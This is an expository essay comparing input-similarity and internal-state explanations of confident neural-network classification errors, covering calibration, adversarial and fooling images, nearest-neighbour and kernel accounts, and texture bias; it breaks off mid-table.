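# Input Similarity and Internal States as Explanations of Confident Neural Network Errors

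## Confident errors and the two ways to explain them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers train a network by feeding it a large set of labelled pictures and adjusting its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the given ones. A trained network is often accurate on new pictures of the same sort, but it sometimes assigns a probability close to 1 to the wrong label. Researchers explain these confident errors either by the picture's resemblance to training pictures with the label the network wrongly chose, or by what happens inside the network between picture and label.

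### From pixels to a probability

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers, x, that record the brightness or colour of each pixel. The basic unit of the network is a neuron, which Petersen and Zech (2025) write as σ(w·x + b) in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight from w, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ. A common choice of σ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The neurons' outputs are called activations, and the pattern of activations an input produces is the network's internal state for that input.

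The last layer produces one number per label. These numbers are the logits, z₁ to zₖ, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

If a classifier gives three labels logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the first label, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to that label, here 0.67. Multiplying all three logits by five keeps the label the same but raises the confidence to 0.99. Adding a hundred to each logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed labels, even when the picture shows something that is not on the list.

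The softmax formula does not guarantee that a network with confidence 0.67 is right 67% of the time. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that softmax outputs have the mathematical form of a distribution but are not necessarily the true probabilities of the classes. The usual check, explained step by step in Valdenegro-Toro's *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. The network is calibrated where the two agree and overconfident where confidence is higher. If a bin holds 200 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95 and only 160 are correct, the gap is 0.15. The expected calibration error, the figure that papers most often report, is the average of these gaps weighted by bin size.

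Overconfidence is common in neural networks. In one example from *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a network that detected vehicles in images gave scores too close to zero and one. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier findings that modern deep networks are much more overconfident than their predecessors, but that vision transformers tend to be better calibrated than older convolutional networks.

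Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A perfectly calibrated network that makes 10,000 predictions at 0.99 confidence will get about 100 of them wrong. A single confident error therefore does not prove that a network is poorly calibrated, and a poor calibration score does not explain why the network gave a particular image its label.

### Three kinds of error

The simplest kind of confident error is the misclassification of an unaltered picture. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected photographs that people find easy to classify but that ResNet-50, a standard network, gets wrong. The classes came from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs on which many of the networks in this literature were trained. In one example, classifiers labelled a swimming American alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel in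 different frames. A second network, which was not used to select the photographs, classified about 2% of them correctly, compared with an estimated 90% for people. The 2% does not reflect accuracy on ordinary photographs, because the researchers had discarded every picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly. Of the 81,413 dragonfly pictures they downloaded, 8,925 remained after this step.

A fooling image looks meaningless to people, but a neural network labels it with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such images with a search that kept whatever raised a network's score for a class. Their examples include television static that a network labelled a motorcycle with over 99% confidence. Static has no correct label, so the mistake is the high confidence.

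The third kind starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would produce a label of their choosing. They found changes that people could hardly see, and displayed a column of assorted altered photographs that the network labelled "ostrich" without exception. Such a change is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered picture is an adversarial example. Petersen and Zech give a definition for the two-label case, which carries over to longer lists. Let h(x) be the network's label and g(x) the label people would give, where g can also take the value "nonsense". Then x′ is an adversarial example to x, with perturbation δ, when three conditions hold:

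- ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, so that x′ lies in a ball of radius δ around x;
- g(x′) = g(x), and that label is not "nonsense";
- h(x) = g(x), but h(x′) ≠ g(x′).

The bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change, and the choice of norm determines the shape of the ball. Szegedy and colleagues used the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the maximum norm, the largest change to any one pixel, which makes the ball a cube. They changed the label the network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph without changing any pixel by more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

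A "small" change can still be visible. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of 0.25 because people can still read the digits easily. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The definition requires that people would still give the altered image its original label, which excludes fooling images because people have no label for them to begin with.

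### Resemblance outside, states inside

The input-similarity explanation fits a schema:

*The network gave input x the label c because x resembles training inputs labelled c, by measure s, more than it resembles training inputs with other labels.*

The similarity explanation is incomplete until a researcher specifies the similarity measure s and a rule for combining many similarities into one verdict. The rule might count only the closest training picture or take a weighted sum over all of them. The researcher must choose both before looking at the network's answer, because almost any two pictures are alike in some respect, and someone who can choose the respect afterwards can "explain" every error. Surface similarity is similarity by a measure chosen without reference to the network. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues report that classifiers associate snow with shovels. If training photographs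 of shovels often contain snow, then a snowy scene with no shovel resembles them, which would explain the label "shovel".

The internal explanation has a schema of its own:

*The network gave input x the label c because x produced internal state z, and the later layers turn states like z into the label c.*

In a loose sense, this is true of every network output, right or wrong, because the logits always come from the activations before them. A useful internal explanation identifies which activations matter, what other inputs produce them, and ideally what happens to the label when an experimenter changes them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network whose task depends on whether things are the same. Its internal state treats two different inputs as a match, which may help explain the wrong label. The paper calls this state a misrepresentation,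 which presupposes some account of what makes a state a representation.

Both schemas can apply to the same error. The snowy scene may produce a shovel-like state because it looks like the shovel photographs. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) sorts explanation methods into those that address individual predictions, those that study internal mechanics and those that trace the influence of the data. The input-similarity schema fits mostly in the third group and the internal schema in the second, though both are meant to explain individual predictions.

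### Four questions in one

The question "Why did the network get this wrong?" combines several questions that need separate answers. One is which inputs the network will get wrong. A good answer could identify in advance the photographs that a network will mislabel without predicting which wrong label each one gets. For example, it could predict that the network will mislabel frames of the swimming alligator, but not that it will label one frame "lynx" and another "fox squirrel".

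A third question is how confident the network is. The worked example above shows that this is a separate question, because multiplying the logits by five raised the confidence from 0.67 to 0.99 without changing the label. Engineers use the same fact to correct overconfidence. In temperature scaling, they divide every logit by the same positive number before applying softmax, which changes the network's confidence but not its labels. An account that predicts labels perfectly may therefore explain nothing about confidence, which is most of what needs explaining about fooling images.

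The fourth question is why this network fails where another does not. Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST digits until a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, got all of them wrong. A network of the same design with 200 neurons per layer got only 6.6% of the same altered digits wrong. Both had trained on the same digits, and their error rates on ordinary test digits were nearly equal, at 1.64% and 1.54%. A resemblance score computed from an altered digit and the training set is the same for both networks, so the explanation must involve a difference between the networks. Nguyen and colleagues found that some fooling images drew at least 99.99% confidence from two networks, while others fooled only the network used to evolve them.

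### Ways to measure likeness

Everything in the input-similarity schema hangs on the measure, and the common ones differ in what they need.

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | Brightness or colour at matching positions | The images |
| Structural similarity | Local patterns of light and dark, after adjustment for brightness and contrast | The images |
| Texture or frequency statistics | Repeated patterns, or the balance of coarse and fine detail, largely regardless of position | The images; for some texture measures, a network's outputs |
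| Human ratings | People's judgments of which items are alike | The images and a group of people |
| Activation distance | The activations that two images produce | The inside of a network |

Pixel distance is the simplest measure of input similarity and the easiest to find fault with. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring a photograph changes its appearance a lot but its pixel values only a little. They collected 484,000 human judgments, most of them choices about which of two distorted image patches was closer to an original. Distances between the activations of trained networks matched these judgments far better than structural similarity did. Networks with random, untrained weights did much worse, so the agreement depends on training as well as architecture. For whole photographs, Peterson,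 Abbott and Griffiths (2017) found in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* that activations predicted people's similarity ratings surprisingly well but missed some of the structure in them.

Human ratings are not a fixed standard either. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on what the person asking cares about. Researchers partly avoid this problem by asking narrower questions. For example, *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) mentions a large dataset in which people picked the odd one out among everyday objects.

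Activation distance needs the most care because its meaning depends on which network supplies the activations. A researcher can use activations from another network to approximate human perception, which keeps the measure independent of the network that made the error. Activations from the erring network itself measure its internal state, so similarity between them is no longer surface similarity. Using another network to approximate human perception also has a known weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that, with adversarial examples, networks assign images that people can barely tell apart to entirely different classes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distance inside a network tracks how different images look to people.

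Whether texture counts as surface similarity depends on how it is measured. Texture statistics can be computed from pixels alone, but Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, used a classifier. They gave it pictures of pure texture in 56 categories and counted the object labels it produced for each category. They then identified the texture in a photograph by finding the category whose pattern of labels best matched the classifier's output for that photograph. People choosing among four textures agreed with the result 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the method seems to pick up something visible. But because it depends on the network's output, its results cannot count as surface similarity.

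### Three kinds of evidence

The measures above draw on different kinds of evidence. The first kind comes from inputs alone: the test picture, the training pictures with their labels, and any human judgments or calculations based on them. A researcher could gather all of it before anyone trained a network.

Behavioural evidence consists of the outputs a network gives to particular inputs, including its confidence, without any measurement of its internal states. Examples include the texture measure of Hoak and colleagues and an error rate on altered digits. Building an adversarial example often requires access to the network's weights, but the finding is still behavioural if the experimenter records only the output label.

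Internal measurements record or change what lies between a network's input and output. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) groups the parts they target into weights, single neurons, subnetworks and the joint activations of whole layers. It also distinguishes observing a network from intervening on it. Observing that a neuron is active for pictures of dogs establishes a correlation, while if the network fails on dogs once the neuron is switched off, that is evidence that the neuron helps to cause the label.

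Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, note that if two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with similar outputs can have quite different activations. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, built an extreme case, a looped network and a simple chain whose outputs follow the same probabilities for every input at a set delay. No number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can tell the two apart. Recording a single interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. They also found a milder case in ordinary training, where 30 networks all reached 100% accuracy on one task but differed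 in how many hidden units carried the answer.

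## Exemplar, nearest-neighbour and kernel accounts of classification

The input-similarity schema does not specify how to measure similarity or how to combine many similarities into one label. Psychologists developed formulas for both long before image classifiers became accurate, because they wanted to predict how people would sort unfamiliar objects. Computer scientists use closely related formulas, sometimes as classifiers and sometimes to describe what a trained network computes.

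### The generalized context model

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky published the generalized context model in 1986. He assumed that people remember individual examples of each category and compare a new item with all of them. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* gives the calculation. Each item is a list of values, one per dimension, such as width or height. The distance between a new item i and a stored item j is

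dᵢⱼ = c × (w₁|xᵢ₁ − xⱼ₁| + w₂|xᵢ₂ − xⱼ₂| + …)

The attention weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one and set how much each dimension counts. The sensitivity c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Similarity itself is sᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ), which is 1 for identical items and close to 0 for distant ones. The probability that a person puts item i in category A rather than B is

P(A | i) = (total similarity to stored items in A) / (total similarity to all stored items)

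Suppose someone remembers two bowls and two cups, then sees an unusually tall bowl that is 7 wide and 8 high. Let c be 1 and the weights on width and height each be 0.5.

| Stored item | Width | Height | Distance from the tall bowl | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 7 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.050 |
| Bowl | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.030 |
| Cup | 4 | 7 | 2.0 | 0.135 |
| Cup | 5 | 9 | 1.5 | 0.223 |

The bowls' similarities add up to 0.080 and the cups' to 0.358, so the probability of "cup" is 0.358/0.438, or 0.82. "Cup" is more probable because the new bowl is as tall as the cups, and with these weights its height outweighs its bowl-like width. Doubling c raises the probability of "cup" to 0.95 without moving any of the items, much as scaling up a network's logits raises its confidence without changing its label. A classifier that only compares inputs can therefore make confident errors, and a table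 can fully explain this one.

### Goodman's objection

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already attacked explanations of this kind in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972). He argued that any two things are alike in some respect, so a claim that they are similar is empty until someone specifies the respects. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport may group luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers about destination and ownership. Goodman added that once the respect is specified, the word "similar" adds little information. For example, saying that a bowl is similar to some cups in height just means that they are all tall.

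This objection applies to the bowl example. With a weight of 0.9 on width and 0.1 on height, the distances become 0.6 and 1.5 to the two bowls and 2.8 and 1.9 to the two cups. The probability of "bowl" is now 0.79 with the same four items, so researchers could account for either answer by choosing the weights after the fact. This is a practical problem because researchers often estimate the weights and the sensitivity from the same responses they want to explain.

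The usual reply to Goodman is that a similarity measure fixed in advance can fail a test. Nosofsky ran such a test in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. People first learned to identify 16 stimuli individually. Nosofsky used their mix-ups to map the stimuli, placing those often confused close together. He then used the map to predict how people would sort the same stimuli in four different category tasks. The predictions were accurate, and they might not have been if the map had misplaced the stimuli. But he got the close fit only by assuming that people shift their attention between dimensions from one task to the next. These attention weights were not fixed in advance, so the test answers Goodman only in part. For two-dimensional stimuli, one weight per task is free to vary.

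Researchers have since extended this approach to photographs. In *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories*, 226 people studied 234 images and then judged whether each of 486 images was old or new. The generalized context model predicts an image's familiarity from its summed similarity to the studied images. The researchers took those similarities from a map they had built separately and describe the results as preliminary support for the map.

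### Nearest neighbours in pixel space

The k-nearest-neighbour method is simpler than Nosofsky's model. It keeps the whole training set, finds the k training items closest to a new input, and outputs the most common label among them. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, trace the idea to the 11th-century *Book of Optics*, where Alhazen used it to explain how people recognise objects. In 1967 Cover and Hart proved that, as the training set grows without limit, the method's error rate is at most twice the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. However, a real collection of photographs is far too sparse for every new picture to have a close neighbour. Chen and Shah also stress that the user must choose the features and the distance, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible.

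The obvious way to compare images is by their raw pixels. This works well on handwritten digits. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues reported in 1998 that a nearest-neighbour classifier using Euclidean distance got about 5% of the MNIST test digits wrong. Pixel comparison works badly on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The notes for Stanford University's CS231n course report an accuracy of 38.6% for the single nearest neighbour by summed pixel differences and about 95% for convolutional networks. Guessing would score 10%.

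These two accuracies limit how much pixel distance can explain. If a network is right on 95% of the pictures and the pixel method on 38.6%, they can both be right on at most 38.6% and give the same wrong label on at most 5%, so they agree on at most 43.6%. Pixel neighbours therefore cannot account for most of the network's labels, but they could still account for its errors, which are only 5% of the pictures. Testing that requires comparing the two classifiers' mistakes item by item, as measures of error consistency do.

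Pixel distance fails partly because it depends on position. Bilgin and Gunestas (2021), in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that two pictures of the same object can be far apart if the object is at the top left of one and the bottom right of the other. They found that the three training pictures closest in pixel distance to the first CIFAR-10 test picture, which shows a cat, were of a deer and two birds.

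Ordinary distance works much better when each input is a short list of meaningful measurements. Bilgin and Gunestas also trained a small network to distinguish three species of iris by the length and width of their petals and sepals. It misclassified two of 50 test flowers. They found the 11 training flowers closest to one of these, a *versicolor*, using the four measurements alone. Most belonged to a different species, and the network classified those neighbours correctly. When they plotted the petal measurements, the misclassified flower lay near the boundary between *versicolor* and *virginica*. This is a very clear example of an input-similarity explanation, because the distances came from the inputs alone and the neighbours made the error unsurprising. However, with only two errors to examine, it is a weak test of the method.

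### Neighbours at every layer

For the cat picture, Bilgin and Gunestas then measured distance between their network's activations. The neighbours became a cat, a deer and another cat. They used this distance for the rest of their work on photographs, as many researchers do.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compared activations at every layer. They ran the whole training set through a finished network and stored each picture's activations. Given a new input, they proceeded as follows:

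1. Run the input through the network and record its activations at each layer.
2. At each layer, find the 75 training pictures whose activations point in the most similar direction.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that carry some other label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Compare that count with the counts for a separate set of labelled calibration pictures, each scored on its own correct label. The share of calibration pictures with an equal or higher count is the label's score.
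5. Output the label with the highest score. The score itself is the prediction's credibility.

With four layers, for example, an input has 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are stop signs, the nonconformity of "stop sign" is 60. If 170 of 850 calibration pictures have a count of 60 or more, "stop sign" scores 0.2. A low score means that unusually few of the neighbouring training pictures have that label, however confident the network is.

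The neighbour vote was about as accurate as the network on MNIST (99.1% against 99.2%), photographs of house numbers (90.9% against 90.6%) and traffic signs (93.6% against 93.4%). Their accuracy differed more on adversarial examples. Papernot and McDaniel altered the traffic signs with three standard attacks. Under one of these, the Carlini–Wagner attack, the network classified 3.0% of the altered signs correctly and the neighbour vote 74.5%. Under another, the basic iterative method, the figures were 6.5% and 13.6%.

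Papernot and McDaniel attribute the recovered labels to the first layers, where an altered picture's neighbours still tend to carry its original label. They also counted the different labels among the 75 neighbours at each layer. The number fell from the input towards the output for both clean and altered signs, but in the lower layers it was higher for the altered signs. They conclude that the perturbation creates an early ambiguity that later leads to the mistake. Their counts show that the ambiguity accompanies the error. Testing whether it causes the error would require removing the ambiguity at a lower layer and checking whether the correct label returned.

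Even so, the counts show that an altered stop sign's neighbours are mixed or correct in the layers closest to the pixels, and that the wrong class takes over deeper in the network. If the sign simply looked like the training pictures of the wrong class, that class should dominate from the start. Papernot and McDaniel attacked the neighbour vote itself by altering digits so that their first-layer activations matched those of a digit from another class. This changed the vote for 19.6% of the MNIST digits and 70.0% of the house numbers, but the altered pictures that succeeded looked ambiguous to people or had visibly turned into the other digit. It seems hard to change a picture's first-layer neighbours without also changing what people see.

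An input can belong to a class by label without being close to other members of that class. Before any layer had acted on the CIFAR-10 cat, its nearest neighbours were a deer and two birds. They overlook this possibility when they argue that whenever a network makes a mistake, some layer must have moved the input away from its correct class because the input belonged to that class to begin with.

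#### The football photograph

Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to examine a single error. A standard network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football "basketball", and earlier researchers had cited this as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to find the ten nearest training pictures in the basketball class. Seven showed black players and three white, and many had a ball in the air. When they cropped out the football, the label changed to "racket". The nearest training pictures in that class all showed white tennis players, mostly against green backgrounds. Papernot and McDaniel suggest that both the ball and skin colour contributed to the first label.

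Goodman's objection applies here. The basketball pictures resemble the photograph in the ball's position and the players' skin colour, white clothing and arm positions, and the list of neighbours does not show which of these mattered. Because the search was restricted to the predicted class, it would have returned ten basketball pictures whatever had caused the label. The crop, a purely behavioural test, is better evidence for the role of the ball, although it also removed some of the surroundings.

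### The choice of layer

In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet18, a network with 20 convolutional layers, and replaced its final decision with a vote among the nearest training pictures, measured at one layer at a time. On CIFAR-10, the vote matched the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19 but did much worse at layer 15. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the middle layers gave the best results. The number of neighbours made little difference compared with the choice of layer.

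The explanation also changed with the layer. For one picture of a blue car against a white background, the nearest neighbours in the first layers had similar colours and smooth surfaces. Around the middle, they shared the shape of the hood and the position of the headlights. Near the output, some had little in common with the test picture beyond being vehicles with wheels. "It resembled these training pictures" therefore means something different at each layer, and accuracy does not identify one layer as the right one.

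A neighbour vote is also a separate classifier from the network. Su, Li and Lease (2023) make this point in *Wrapper Boxes*, where they feed language models' activations into nearest-neighbour classifiers and other simple methods for tasks such as detecting toxic speech. The neighbours faithfully explain the simple classifier's answer, because the classifier uses them to produce it, but they do not necessarily explain the language model's answer, which is computed differently and may differ. This matters most for errors, because if the vote and the network disagree on a misclassified picture, the neighbours explain a label that the network never gave.

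Neighbours can also help people without describing the network's computation. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge a network's labels for handwritten digits in Kannada, a script they did not know. One group saw the nearest neighbours by a measure built from the network's activations and weights, and the other saw training pictures chosen for being typical of the predicted class. When the network's label was wrong, people rated its correctness at 2.83 out of 5 with the nearest neighbours and 2.49 with the typical pictures. The typical pictures were farther from the test digit, which made the mismatch easier to see. That they helped people recognise wrong labels is not evidence that they had more to do with why the network gave those labels.

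### A network as a kernel machine

In all these methods, a researcher chooses the layer and the distance. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, argues that training itself determines the right measure. A kernel is a function K that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine computes its output as a weighted sum of those scores:

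y = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + b

Here x is the new input, b is a constant, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the training inputs. The similarity totals in Nosofsky's model have this form, with a weight of 1 for each stored member of the category.

The derivation starts from gradient descent, the standard way of training networks. Let w be the list of all the network's weights, and let L be the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training labels. The gradient ∇L lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Each training step moves the weights a small distance ε downhill:

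wₛ₊₁ = wₛ − ε∇L(wₛ)

As the steps shrink towards zero, the weights follow a smooth path over time t, with dw/dt = −∇L(w). The network's output y for a fixed input x changes along this path because the weights change. By the chain rule,

dy/dt = −Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂L/∂wⱼ)

where j runs over the weights. But the loss depends on the weights only through the outputs yᵢ for the training inputs. Write L′ᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to yᵢ. Then ∂L/∂wⱼ = Σᵢ L′ᵢ(∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ), and substituting this and regrouping the terms gives

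dy/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂y/∂wⱼ)(∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ)

The function Kₜ, the tangent kernel, is large when the same changes to the weights would move the outputs for x and xᵢ in the same direction. If the output for training picture xᵢ is too low, the next step raises it and also raises the output for every input similar to xᵢ under the tangent kernel.

Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the final output:

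y = y₀ − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

where y₀ is the output before training. Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, xᵢ) as the integral of Kₜ(x, xᵢ) along the path. He then multiplies and divides each term by it, which produces the form of a kernel machine, with b = y₀ and

aᵢ = −∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

#### What the path kernel compares

For a linear model, y = w·x, the gradient with respect to the weights is x, so the tangent kernel is x·xᵢ throughout training and can be calculated from the inputs alone. In a neural network, the kernel also depends on the weights. Take a single neuron with output y = v·σ(ux + h), where σ sets negative values to zero, and let u = v = 1 and h = −1. The inputs 0.9 and 1.1 are close together, but the neuron's gradient is zero at 0.9, so the tangent kernel between them is 0. The kernel between 1.1 and 5 is 6.9. If training moves h to 0, the kernel between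 0.9 and 1.1 rises from 0 to 2.98, although neither input has changed.

Domingos presents this independence from ordinary distance as a strength, giving the example of a sine wave, whose peaks can be far apart as inputs but close together by their gradients. The path kernel therefore does not measure surface similarity. The slope of the output with respect to a weight is the activation feeding into that weight, multiplied by how strongly the receiving neuron's summed input affects the output. Comparing two inputs by their gradients thus means comparing the internal states they produce at every stage of training.

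#### Coefficients that depend on the test input

In an ordinary kernel machine, each training example's weight does not depend on the new input x. Domingos acknowledges that in his version both the weights aᵢ and b depend on x. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and prefer to stop at the integral, before the multiplication and division. They note that at that point the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

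The objection is substantive because almost any function fits the formula if the coefficients may vary with x, since one can choose coefficients for each input that give the right total. We therefore learn very little about the network from the final form. The theorem's substantive result is in the integral, which relates each training example's contribution to its loss and its gradient over the course of training.

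Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the dependence for classifiers and dropped the assumption of infinitely small steps. For each actual training step, they hold the gradients for the training inputs fixed and average the gradient for the test input along the line from the old weights to the new ones. The network's output is then exactly a sum of kernel machines, one per step. These merge into a single kernel machine if the slope of the loss stays constant throughout training. To get a constant slope, they treat the logarithms of the network's probabilities as its output. The standard loss for classifiers is minus the log-probability of the correct label, so its slope with respect to that log-probability is always −1. They also set the last layer's weights to zero at the start, so that b is the same for every input.

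This kernel has been computed to machine precision for small image networks. Its coefficients are now constants, which answers the objection. But computing it requires the weights from every training step and the gradients for both inputs at each step.

Most networks train on random batches of examples, often with methods that adjust the step size for each weight. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to several such methods, including Adam. Its formula gives the network's expected output, with an error proportional to the step size. The formula requires smooth neurons, so it does not cover the cut-off σ in the example above. The paper also reports that trained networks do much better than kernel methods that keep the kernel fixed at its random starting point. Changes in the kernel during training are therefore an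 important part of what the network learns, which counts against Domingos's suggestion that gradient descent only selects from features the architecture has already fixed.

### Tracing a label to its training data

Other methods directly measure how much each training example contributed to an output, rather than how similar it is to the input. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* splits a network's score for a test input into a weighted sum over the activations of training examples. Examples with positive weights raise the score and those with negative weights lower it, so the method can identify training pictures that counted for or against a wrong label.

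Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to neural networks in 2017, estimate how the loss on a test input would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. The estimate combines the gradients for the two inputs with the second derivatives of the training loss, so it requires full access to the weights. According to Su and colleagues, the calculation takes np² + p³ operations for n training examples and p weights. For a network with a million weights, the second term alone is 10¹⁸, so in practice researchers approximate the calculation.

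Datamodels, introduced by Ilyas, Park and colleagues in 2022, require no access to a network's internals. The researcher trains many networks on random subsets of the training data, records each one's output for the same test picture, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which training examples the subset included. This requires the full training set and enough computing power to train all the networks. Datamodels describe what networks trained in this way tend to do, so they cannot explain why one network mislabels a picture that another, trained on the same data, gets right.

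Neither method requires the influential examples to look like the test picture. If removing a set of training pictures would correct an error, those pictures helped cause it. Testing whether they did so by resembling the test picture requires a separate measure of resemblance.

### The measure and the network

A similarity measure chosen without reference to the network can fail, as pixel distance does on photographs. Most measures that closely track the network's behaviour use its activations or gradients. When such a measure places a misclassified picture among training pictures that carry the label the network wrongly gave it, this shows that the picture produced an internal state like theirs. The explanation then follows the internal schema, and the training pictures serve only to identify the state. It may still be useful, since a researcher can remove those pictures, retrain the network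 and see whether the error goes away.

The exact kernel of Bell and colleagues is the extreme case. They constructed it from the network's own training, so it reproduces every output of the network, including every error. Because this match is guaranteed, it is no evidence that resemblance between the inputs caused the label. The reply to Goodman relied on measures that could turn out wrong, so it does not apply to this kernel.

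The iris example shows that a similarity measure can be independent of the network and still account for an error, at least when the inputs are a few well-chosen measurements. For photographs, people's similarity ratings and the activations of a different network are intermediate options, since either can fail to predict the error. If a second network's activations did predict it, the result would still be ambiguous, because the two networks might be responding to a resemblance in the pictures, or similar training might have given them similar internal states.

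## Ordinary errors caused by texture, background and familiar wording

The input-similarity explanation works best when a misclassified input obviously shares a feature with the wrong class. A researcher can then answer Goodman's objection by naming that feature, such as texture or background, instead of appealing to overall similarity. The explanation is stronger if the researcher named the feature before looking at the errors, and if changing only that feature changes the network's answer.

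### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks recognise objects by their shape or by their texture, the repeated pattern on a surface. They made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one kind of object with the texture of another:

1. They collected ten object photographs on white backgrounds for each of 16 categories, such as cat, clock and truck, and three pictures of pure texture per category. Elephant skin is one example. For objects such as bottles, a crowd of bottles served as the texture.
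2. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly.
3. They merged an object photograph with a texture picture by style transfer. This method adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's activations resemble those for the object photograph, while the correlations between activations resemble those for the texture picture.
4. They showed the 1,280 merged images to people and to the networks, and recorded which of the 16 categories each chose.

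People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told people that no answer was right or wrong.

ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with 71% confidence. When the cat was given an elephant's skin, the network labelled it "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. Geirhos and colleagues tested people and four networks on a set of images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. They concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture.

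They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. Its share of shape answers was 81%. Since the architecture was the same, the bias toward texture must come largely from the training pictures.

The researchers named texture as the relevant cue before running the test, and swapping the texture changed the label. But the artificial images limit what the experiment shows. A network may follow texture when texture and shape conflict, and still make good use of shape in ordinary photographs, where the two agree.

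### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict test pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline, so a "texture" answer may have been based on those. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covered more of the image than shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

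Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. To disrupt overall shape, they cut images into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6×6 grid to break up local shape as well. In other tests, they smoothed the texture with a filter or removed the colour. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change.

| Classifier | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
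|---|---|---|---|---|
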